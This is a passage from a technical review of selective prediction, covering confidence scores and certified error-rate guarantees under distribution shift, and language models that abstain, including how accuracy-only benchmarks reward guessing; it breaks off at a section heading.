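They compared a dozen scores on ordinary convolutional networks and also tested most of them on vision transformers. One was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The next table compares it with softmax response on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The numbers are AURC, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because error rates differ between test sets.

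| Test data | Softmax response | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Subclass shift | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance did worse wherever the classes stayed the same and better on two of the three sets of new classes. Across the whole benchmark, softmax response, alone or averaged over dropout runs, was best or nearly best on every ordinary test set and every shift without new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beats softmax response across a realistic range of failures.

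Results on familiar data were a poor guide to results after a shift. On familiar cancer slides from Camelyon17, the reserve of Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC of any score on a convolutional network, 0.004 compared with 0.010 for softmax response. On slides from a different hospital, its AURC was 0.218, worse than the 0.143 for softmax response. With a vision transformer, averaging over dropout runs was slightly better than plain softmax response on familiar slides and almost five times worse on the new ones. Deep Gamblers and dropout averaging change the classifier's predictions, so these figures don't show whether the ranking or the accuracy got worse.

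The benchmark also revealed a rounding error in many earlier comparisons. The usual 32-bit format rounds softmax values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so inputs that should have different ranks tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers cut the AURC of softmax response from 0.0035 to 0.00095. A new score can therefore appear to beat softmax response only because the comparison used 32-bit numbers. Scores computed directly from the logits avoid this rounding.

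### Margins between logits

Liang and colleagues proposed one such score, the gap between the two largest logits. They also tried a version that first divides the distance to each class boundary by the length of that class's weight vector, and the two gave similar results. Dividing all the logits by a temperature scales every gap equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. As the temperature falls towards zero, the ranking given by softmax response approaches the ranking given by the gap.

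Despite this stability, the gap is sometimes the worse score. In the eleven-class example from the first section, the gap ranks image B above image A at every temperature. But if the probabilities at T = 2 are the true ones, the prediction for A is right 65% of the time and the prediction for B only 42%, because B's ten other classes, though individually less likely than the top class, have a combined probability of 58%.

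Liang and colleagues tested the scores on EVA, a large image network with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They mixed the ordinary test images with corrupted ones, with photographs from unknown classes, or with both. They also included a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples for comparison. The table shows selective risk averaged over all coverages (AURC, as a percentage) and over coverages up to 10%.

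| Ordinary images mixed with | Gap, all coverages | Softmax response, all coverages | Nearest neighbours, all coverages | Gap, up to 10% | Softmax response, up to 10% | Nearest neighbours, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| corrupted images | 4.8% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| unknown classes | 11.7% | 12.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.2% |
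| both | 5.4% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 1.2% |

The gap's advantage was greatest at low coverage. When the mixture included unknown classes, the selective risk of softmax response rose again as coverage approached zero, nearly reaching the error rate at full coverage. In that range, a hospital that raised the softmax threshold to be more careful would have got more errors per answer.

The last row is an easier test than the one that adds only unknown classes to the ordinary images, even though it also includes corrupted images. There were 50,000 ordinary images, 950,000 corrupted ones and 17,256 from unknown classes. Unknown classes therefore made up 26% of the images when mixed only with ordinary ones, but less than 2% when the corrupted images were added, so the last row mainly measures performance on corrupted images.

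The gap did not beat softmax response everywhere. On photographs from wildlife cameras in familiar and new places, AURC was 10.0% for the gap and 10.1% for softmax response. On Amazon reviews by familiar and new reviewers, it was 14.2% for the gap and 14.0% for softmax response. The shifts were also mild. Adding photographs from new places hardly changed AURC, and adding new reviewers raised it by less than two percentage points.

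### Comparing correct and incorrect training examples

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derived new scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. According to the lemma, the best way to rank inputs is by the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). By Bayes' rule, for a classifier of accuracy a,

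P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = ( a / (1 − a) ) · p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by the true probability of being right, which Chow's rule already uses. The lemma's contribution is to suggest new ways of estimating that ranking. One of the scores that Heng and Soh propose works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training examples and divide them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
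2. For a new input, find its k nearest neighbours in each set, using the network's internal features. Values of k from 25 to 50 worked well.
3. Take the average log distance to the misclassified neighbours and subtract the average log distance to the correctly classified ones.

If every misclassified neighbour is at distance 6 and every correctly classified one at distance 2, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Distances of 60 and 20 give the same score, although that input is ten times as far from all the training examples. The score measures whether an input is more like the correctly classified examples or the misclassified ones, and does not directly measure how unfamiliar it is. The other new score makes the same comparison with Mahalanobis distances.

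The claim that these scores are optimal may not hold on shifted data, because the lemma concerns the densities in the data the system receives, whereas both scores estimate them from training examples. After a shift, an input may have features similar to those of correctly classified training examples and still be misclassified. The method also needs a reasonable number of misclassified training examples, and a network that fits its training data perfectly has none.

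Heng and Soh tested their scores on EVA, on a CLIP model that matches images to text descriptions, and on a language model that rates Amazon reviews. They usually got the best results by adding one of the new scores to the gap between logits or to softmax response. The table shows AURC rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The shifted test sets also include the ordinary test data. The last column gives the best combination for each row, chosen after the results were known, so it slightly overstates performance.

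| Network and test data | Softmax response | Gap between logits | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary images | 0.542 | 0.246 | 0.187 |
| CLIP, with sketches | 0.524 | 0.234 | 0.196 |
| CLIP, with corrupted images | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| EVA, ordinary images | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| EVA, with corrupted images | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.143 |
| Amazon reviews, with new reviewers | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.387 |

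On images, most of the improvement over softmax response came from the gap alone. The gap lowered CLIP's average score over all seven image datasets from 0.387 to 0.200, and adding the nearest-neighbour comparison lowered it further to 0.163. On reviews, the gap was slightly worse than softmax response, and the best combination was only slightly better. Adding the nearest-neighbour comparison to the gap improved CLIP's results on ordinary images even with only 1% of the labelled images.

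### When specialised scores beat softmax response

The gap's advantage on ImageNet also appears without shift. With CLIP, it was larger on ordinary images than on the mixture with corrupted ones. With EVA, Liang and colleagues found a difference in AURC of about one percentage point in all four mixtures, including the one without shift. The gap seems to correct a weakness in how these networks' softmax responses rank inputs, and networks without that weakness gain little from it. This may also explain why the gap's results on ImageNet differ so much from those on the wildlife and review datasets.

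Measures of unfamiliarity help mainly when the inputs include unknown classes. Otherwise they tend to rank errors worse than softmax response, as Jaeger and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Heng and Soh found for most of the outlier scores they tried. A classifier may easily label an unfamiliar image yet struggle with a familiar one that is ambiguous. *ShiftGuard* also reports that, on CIFAR-10, including the distance from the predicted class's average features in a score based on softmax response and entropy lowered the score's AUROC for errors from 0.924 to 0.881. That experiment used one network and no shifted data.

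Methods that separate kinds of uncertainty have not solved the problem either. Mutual information measures how much several predictions for the same input disagree. Jaeger and colleagues computed it from dropout runs and found no particular advantage on new classes, although in theory it should be especially useful there because it reflects a lack of knowledge.

Softmax response in 64-bit precision is a reasonable starting point for a developer, and the gap between logits is easy to test alongside it. A more specialised score is worth using only if it beats both on a mixture of data close to what the system will receive, and that mixture is hard to guess in advance.

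### A fixed threshold on new ultrasound images

Few of these comparisons test a system with its thresholds already set, as a hospital would install it. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system, which advises whether a thyroid nodule needs a biopsy. The system averages the predictions of five networks and measures their disagreement by mutual information. If the disagreement is high or the probability of cancer is intermediate, a radiologist reviews the image. Otherwise, the system advises for or against a biopsy.

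The researchers developed the system on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 images, and then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

| Measure | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 83.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Average calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |

Coverage fell from 69% to 16%, much like the system that answered only 200 of 1,000 inputs. A new threshold alone would not fix this, because the networks had also become worse at distinguishing cancers from benign nodules. The system sent most images for review instead of giving automatic advice, but the higher review rate doesn't show how reliable the advice was on the remaining 100 or so images. On TN5000, the system had wrongly suggested no biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant images.

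Cancers made up 71.5% of the images in the TN5000 collection and 38.4% in TN3K. The researchers also had to crop the nodules differently because one collection marked them with boxes and the other with exact outlines. The study therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from the patients, the equipment or the cropping. The choice of disagreement measure may also have mattered, because on TN5000 softmax response and the variance of the five predictions both ranked errors better than mutual information, which was used to decide referrals. Sadib and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system and checking its thresholds at each new site before any clinical use.

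## Guaranteed error rates and what distribution shift does to them

A hospital may want a guarantee on a selective classifier's future error rate as well as a measurement of its past one. Labelled data can provide such a guarantee for any network and any confidence score, even a poor one. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled data. Risk-Averse Calibration's guarantee requires the same condition.

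### A bound from 300 answers

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold τ in advance and runs the system on labelled calibration inputs not used in training. The system answers 300 of them and makes no errors. If its true selective risk were 1%, the probability of 300 correct answers would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and at any higher risk it would be lower. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the selective risk is below about 1%.

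The same reasoning works when there are some errors, and Geifman and El-Yaniv used it in 2017 to set thresholds for deep networks. Let the system make k errors in m answers, and let δ be the acceptable probability that the claim is false. The upper bound on selective risk is the b that solves

C(m,0) · (1 − b)^m + C(m,1) · b · (1 − b)^(m−1) + … + C(m,k) · b^k · (1 − b)^(m−k) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m answers. The left side is the probability of at most k errors if the true risk is b. With no errors, the solution is b = 1 − δ^(1/m), which is 0.99% for m = 300 and δ = 0.05.

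The calculation is not valid if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, because the best result is partly luck. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects for this. The probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is no more than the original δ.

| Errors in 300 answers | Bound for one threshold fixed in advance | Bound after trying 100 thresholds |
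|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.6% |

With 100 thresholds, a 1% bound takes 757 answers without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the correction by trying fewer thresholds. Their algorithm lowers the threshold when the bound is below the target and raises it otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 calibration inputs need 13 steps. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 78.6% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of its answers wrong. For all six targets, the error rate on the answered test images stayed below the reported bound.

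The bounds Geifman and El-Yaniv report look too tight. For the 1% target, the system made about 31 errors in 3,900 calibration answers, and they report a bound of 0.99%. The formula gives about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or 1.5% after correcting for 13 steps. Guaranteeing a 1% error rate at that confidence would have required a stricter threshold and therefore lower coverage.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalises the method by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit r. The p-value is the probability, or an upper bound on the probability, of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly r. The procedure keeps the thresholds whose hypotheses it rejects and limits the probability of any false rejection to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps respects the limit. The developer can then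 choose the kept threshold with the highest coverage, using the same calibration data.

One way to limit false rejections is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, but fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

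The testing order can cause problems because strict thresholds leave few answers to test. For an error limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, a threshold at which the classifier answers fewer than 299 calibration inputs fails the test even if every answer is right. If that threshold comes first, the procedure stops and certifies no threshold.

Earlier methods of this kind required the risk to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can both rise and fall, as the bumps in the ten-input curve show. Learn then Test can still control it, because it does not have this requirement. It can also control several risks at once, and losses other than whether a prediction is right or wrong.

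### Limiting tail risk

All these bounds concern an average, but *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends a related method, conformal risk control, to CVaR. Conformal risk control adjusts a setting, such as a threshold, so that the expected loss on the next input is at most r. It adds one imaginary input with the largest possible loss to the N calibration inputs, then picks the most permissive setting at which the average of all N + 1 losses is at most r.

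To limit CVaR at level α, Yeh and colleagues first replace each loss L by

t + max(0, L − t)/α

This is the cut-off formula from the discussion of CVaR training, applied to one loss at a time. The developer must choose the cut-off t without using the calibration data.

Suppose the loss is the share of tumour pixels that a network misses in a scan, with α = 0.1 and a cut-off of t = 0.2. Among 99 calibration scans, five have a loss of 0.4 and the rest at most 0.2. The five larger losses exceed the cut-off by a total of 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the imaginary scan, with a loss of 1, adds 0.8. The average of the replaced losses is 0.2 + 1.8/(0.1 × 100) = 0.38. This setting is acceptable if the hospital allows the network to miss an average of 38% of tumour pixels in the worst tenth of scans.

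As in training, CVaR adds little when answers are simply right or wrong, because a limit on CVaR is then a stricter limit on errors. The condition can still reduce to a limit on errors when abstentions also carry a loss. For example, with a loss of 0.2 per abstention, α = 0.1, t = 0.2 and a CVaR limit of 0.4, the system may answer at most 2.5% of all inputs wrongly.

Conformal risk training builds this adjustment into the network's training. It splits each training batch in two, chooses the setting on one part and measures performance on the other. It then updates the network's weights, taking into account how they affect the chosen setting. Yeh and colleagues report better average performance than from adjusting a finished network, on a tumour task where they limited missed pixels and a battery-storage task where they limited the tail of financial losses. Neither task involved abstention.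 The guarantee again requires calibration data and new inputs to be exchangeable.

### A 90% guarantee under noise

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their classifier is a decision tree whose rules can partially apply to an input. On seven tabular datasets, they calibrated two kinds of prediction set for an inclusion rate of 90%. They then added random noise to every feature of the test inputs. The table compares clean inputs with inputs where each feature's noise had the same standard deviation as the feature.

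| Prediction sets | Inclusion rate, clean | Inclusion rate, noisy | Labels per set, clean | Labels per set, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 90% | 55.0% | about 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Based on plausibility | about 90% | 77.3% | 1.35 | 4.10 |

The classifier's accuracy fell to 50.2%, but the standard sets stayed as small as before because the classifier remained confident on noisy inputs. These sets contain every label whose probability is above a cut-off fixed during calibration. A selective classifier that answers whenever the set has a single label would have kept almost all of its coverage. If none of the sets were empty, it would have answered at least 91% of the inputs and got at least 40% of those answers wrong.

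The alternative sets use each label's plausibility, which is the evidence for that label plus a general allowance for ignorance. Rules apply only weakly to values outside the training range, so the allowance grows on such inputs and more labels remain plausible. The sets widened as intended, but they still included the true label well under 90% of the time. With about four labels per set, a selective classifier would probably have abstained on most inputs.

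Strong noise suits this method because it pushes features outside their training range. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also ran a milder test. They trained on the lower half of one feature's range and tested on the upper half, with that feature hidden from the classifier. Inclusion rates were 69.7% for the plausibility sets and 66.7% for the standard ones. The ignorance allowance also gave no useful information about new classes whose features stayed within the training range.

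### Reweighting under covariate shift

A guarantee for shifted data needs some other assumption in place of a shared distribution. Under covariate shift, the relation of label to input stays the same, so old labelled inputs remain useful if each one counts in proportion to how common its kind has become. The weight of an input x is the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the old data)

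The earlier system answers 50% of inputs from group A, with errors in 2% of those answers, and 20% of inputs from group B, with errors in 10%. On 1,000 calibration inputs, 800 of them from A, it gives 400 answers in A with 8 errors and 40 answers in B with 4 errors, for an unweighted selective risk of 2.7%. If four-fifths of new inputs come from B, each A input in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B input a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted totals are 18 errors and 260 answers, which give a selective risk of 6.9%.

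Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Four actual errors account for 16 of the 18 weighted errors. The 440 weighted answers give about as precise an estimate as 102 unweighted ones would, by a common rule of thumb that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

The method also needs an upper limit on the weights, meaning that no kind of input is more than, say, ten times as common in the new data as in the old. An eleventh animal species absent from the old data violates this limit. The method does not cover the noise test either, because noise weakens the relation between the recorded features and the label, and even perfect weights would not have restored the inclusion rate.

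### Certifying risk and coverage together

A system can meet a limit on selective risk by abstaining on almost everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore certify two things at once under covariate shift, a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on the new data. Their procedure needs labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones:

1. Before seeing the data, the developer divides the input space into cells and lists the candidate thresholds.
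2. The procedure estimates one weight per cell, by comparing the cell's share of the new data with its share of the old.
3. For each threshold, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average of w · (ℓ − r) over the old inputs, counting abstentions as zero. A negative average means that selective risk on the new data is below r. The bound must be negative by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
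4. It also computes a lower confidence bound on coverage from new inputs, without using weights or labels.
5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it returns the one with the highest certified coverage. If none passes, it refuses to certify the system.

The guarantee assumes that the weight is constant within each cell. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can certify every feasible case, however much data it has. They also simulated a shift that made error-prone inputs more common within cells. The certification procedure could not detect this shift and certified thresholds that violated the guaranteed limits.

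A user can check only part of this premise. With unlabelled data, they can see how each cell's share has changed and treat large weights as a warning, but they can't tell whether labels still depend on inputs in the same way. Liu and colleagues note that inputs alone also don't reveal the bias from uneven weights within a cell.

The procedure needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 1,024 settings, it certified 583 when given the true weights and 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. A comparison method that treated its estimates as exact certified something in every setting and violated its guarantee significantly often in 662 of them. In one setting, certification became reliable at 16,384 samples with known weights and at 1,048,576 with estimated ones, though Liu and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in other ways. Using more cells makes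 the premise more plausible but requires more data. With about a million samples, the procedure always succeeded with 4 cells, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

Requiring a minimum coverage also takes more data. Each risk limit has a highest achievable coverage, and halving the gap between the required coverage and that maximum roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on real data by calibrating two language models on SQuAD questions and asking for at most 10% errors and at least 60% coverage on questions about news articles. The procedure did not certify either model in any of the 1,000 runs per model. Using the test labels, they later estimated that the models could answer only 5% and 21% of the questions at that error rate, so withholding certification appears to have been correct. For the weaker model, Llama-3-8B, the comparison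 method reported success in 99.9% of runs, with an actual error rate of about 28%.

### Labelled batches from the new data

If the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, the developer needs new labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a system that collects them in batches. A language model chooses among listed options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message, and a second model estimates the risk of error from signals such as the gap between the two largest probabilities. The system sets a threshold for each regime (a known kind of data) by fixed-sequence testing with δ = 0.1, and assigns each new input to the most similar regime. If no regime is similar enough, or if an alarm has detected a shift, it uses the stricter of two thresholds certified earlier.

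The guarantee holds within a regime if future inputs come from the same distribution as that regime's labelled batch. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured coverage and error rates under such shifts instead. They tested each model 27 times, once for each combination of nine shifted datasets and three training runs, with a target error rate of 10%. The table gives average coverage and the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded the target.

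| Method | Over target, small model | Coverage, small model | Over target, larger model | Coverage, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Softmax response with a certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Answer if the prediction set has one label | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |

The learned risk score probably accounted for most of the difference for the small model. A version of that score with a single certified threshold for all data exceeded the target in 5 tests for the small model and 3 for the larger one. Assigning inputs to regimes had little effect.

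Small batches of labelled data also limit the error rate a system can certify. The experiments on adapting to new regimes had 160 labelled examples per regime for setting the threshold. Even if the system answered all 160 correctly, it could certify an error rate no lower than 1.4%, and to certify 5% it could make at most four errors. Without labels from the new data, at a 5% target, the small model abstained on every shifted input and the larger one answered 1.4% of them.

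This premise is the easiest to check, because a user can label more inputs and measure the error rate directly. Some changes can be detected without labels. A test that compared the frequencies of predicted labels with their usual values detected 95–99% of changes in the class mix, which detectors based on confidence or internal features missed. A regime can still change after its batch has been labelled, and a certified threshold can miss its target even without further change, because the guarantee allows a 10% chance of failure (δ). In one run, Saeed and colleagues recertified the thresholds for the original tasks after the models had adapted to new data. The error rate was 4.7% for the larger model and 11.6% for the small one, though the small model's result may be due to chance because the test had only a few hundred items.

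### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

The last approach allows new inputs to be completely unlike the old ones. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors call their version PQ learning, where P is the old distribution of inputs and Q is the new one. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It must make few errors on Q and abstain on few future inputs from P. Without the second requirement, it could meet the first by abstaining on everything.

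The two requirements together also limit abstentions on the new data. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. If a tenth of new inputs are of kinds absent from the old data and the rest follow the old distribution, the distance is 0.1, so a learner that abstains on 3% of old inputs abstains on at most 13% of new ones. The error limit is a share of all new inputs, including those the learner abstains on, so the selective risk can exceed it if coverage is low.

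*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces the two requirements with Chow's losses of 1 for an error and c for an abstention. Its algorithm considers every rule in a known family that fits all the training labels. It then chooses where to abstain to minimize the largest total loss on the unlabelled new inputs that any of these rules could produce. The true rule is one of them, so the actual loss can't exceed this worst case.

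Suppose there are ten new inputs, and each abstention adds c = 0.2 to the loss while each wrong answer adds 1. Ten rules fit the training data, and each contradicts the classifier on a different input. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy answers only when all the rules agree, so it abstains on all ten inputs, for a total loss of 2. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm answers all ten, because whichever rule is correct, at most one answer is wrong and the total loss is at most 1. If instead the only other rule that fits the data contradicts the classifier on five inputs, answering those five could add 5 to the loss, while abstaining on them adds 1, so the algorithm abstains on them.

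For two classes and n inputs from each distribution, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss per new input is at most

c · (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of rules is. With c = 0.2, a distance of 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The first term is what a system would pay if it knew exactly which tenth of the inputs was new and abstained on it. Kalai and Kanade prove a similar result for an attacker who replaces some of the test inputs, with an extra loss of at most c for each replaced input. In PQ learning, the corresponding error term shrinks only in proportion to the square root of d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

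The premise is that one rule in the known family gives the correct label for every old and new input, without noise. A user can refute this by finding that no rule in the family fits the training data, but cannot confirm it, because it also covers inputs that nobody has labelled. An input from an eleventh species violates the premise because its true label is not one of the classes.

For large neural networks, coverage can fall to zero even if the distribution hasn't changed. If the family is flexible enough to fit the training labels together with any labels on the new inputs, then for any answer the classifier could give, some rule fits the training data but gives a different answer. The algorithm therefore abstains on every new input.

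## Language models that can decline to answer

Selective prediction works differently for language models because they answer in text. A person or a program has to judge whether the text is correct, whereas a classifier's answer only has to match the label. A whole answer has no single softmax value, so the confidence score needs another source. The model can also learn to abstain by writing "I don't know". This kind of abstention has no explicit score or threshold, but coverage and selective risk are still easy to measure.

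### Judging answers and measuring confidence

Automatic grading makes many mistakes on free text. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) graded short factual answers by looking for an exact match in a list of accepted answers. An annotator reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so these figures do not estimate the overall error rate.

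The alternative is to use another language model to judge whether a reply counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this, and its judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. This score is often badly calibrated, and when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, its probability is split among the phrasings. Developers can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the logits of those two words. Other methods are to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, check whether several sampled answers agree, or train a small network on the model's internal activations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* instead gets the score from a second network, which checks how strongly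 the evidence supports or contradicts each condition that a scientific claim depends on.

### A score that sets the break-even probability

A test that measures only accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability p then earns p on average, which is never less than the 0 for "I don't know". To make abstaining worthwhile, a test can instead give 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for an error and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

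p · (1 − τ) − (1 − p) · τ = p − τ

so answering pays when p is above τ. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − τ. Among answered questions, a share of 1 − selective risk is correct, which gives

average utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

A system therefore beats one that always abstains only if its accuracy on answered questions is above τ.

Suppose τ = 0.75 and there are 100 questions. A model that answers 80 of them and gets 8 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%, so its average utility is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 per question. A model that answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong has an average utility of 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, even though its accuracy over all 100 questions is higher, with 80 correct answers to the first model's 72. If the second model differs from the first only by guessing where the first abstains, 8 of its 20 guesses are right, and guessing with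 40% accuracy lowers the average utility whenever τ is above 0.4.

### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests scored only on accuracy are one reason language models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

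Part of the explanation in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at classifying statements as valid or invalid, apart from some correction terms. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a stated birthday is correct if that birthday was missing from its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

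Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They prove that when every response scores either 0 or 1 and abstaining scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rate an abstention below a passable answer with invented facts.

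Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the score above divided by 1 − τ, so the break-even probability is the same. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9, although the paper gives 2 for t = 0.75. The two versions differ when scores are averaged over several targets, because dividing by 1 − t gives more weight to the higher ones.

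Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty chosen. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every target t by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. They want to add such targets to established benchmarks because they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

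Published replies have mostly agreed with Kalai and colleagues. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences also rewards confidence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea is not new, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had criticised binary grading before them.

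A more serious limitation is that the argument identifies the best strategy for a test-taker but doesn't measure how much benchmarks have influenced real models. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. The incentive to guess can also be tiny, since a blind guess at a birthday gains only 1/365 of a point on average.

Experiments show that rewarding accuracy alone makes a model guess more. In early experiments, Terven and colleagues trained one version of each of three models with such a reward and another with the τ-based score. On trivia questions, the second version of each model had a higher average utility, by 0.13 to 0.34. This is partly by design, because the second version was trained on utility. Even so, the second versions' utilities were only between −0.03 and 0.03, close to the 0 that a model earns by never answering.

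### Default answers after fine-tuning

A model may also guess because its fine-tuning examples taught it to. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of questions and answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, focused on the examples whose answers the pretrained model does not know. The model cannot connect these questions to their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they tend to get. The researchers hypothesize that the model then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. Its default answer would therefore reflect only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, whereas the default output of a classifier trained from scratch reflects the whole training set.

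They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. To find out which trivia questions were unfamiliar, they sampled 12 answers to each from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
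- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread at random over all questions, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The third version serves as a control and shows that examples of abstention make a model selective only if they are paired with questions the model cannot answer. Those questions differ from model to model, so a dataset made for one model may train another to guess, or to abstain on questions it can answer.

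Multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards 50% for each of those letters.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out responses and receives rewards. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3 and abstained when it was 0. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward only if the probability of being correct is above 0.6.

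Many training pipelines take their rewards from a second model, called a reward model, which can also misjudge unfamiliar content. When the unfamiliar examples in its training data were all correct, the reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct. Kang and colleagues found that such overestimates did more harm than underestimates, and they proposed training reward models to give low ratings to unfamiliar content.

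### Training the model or training a selector

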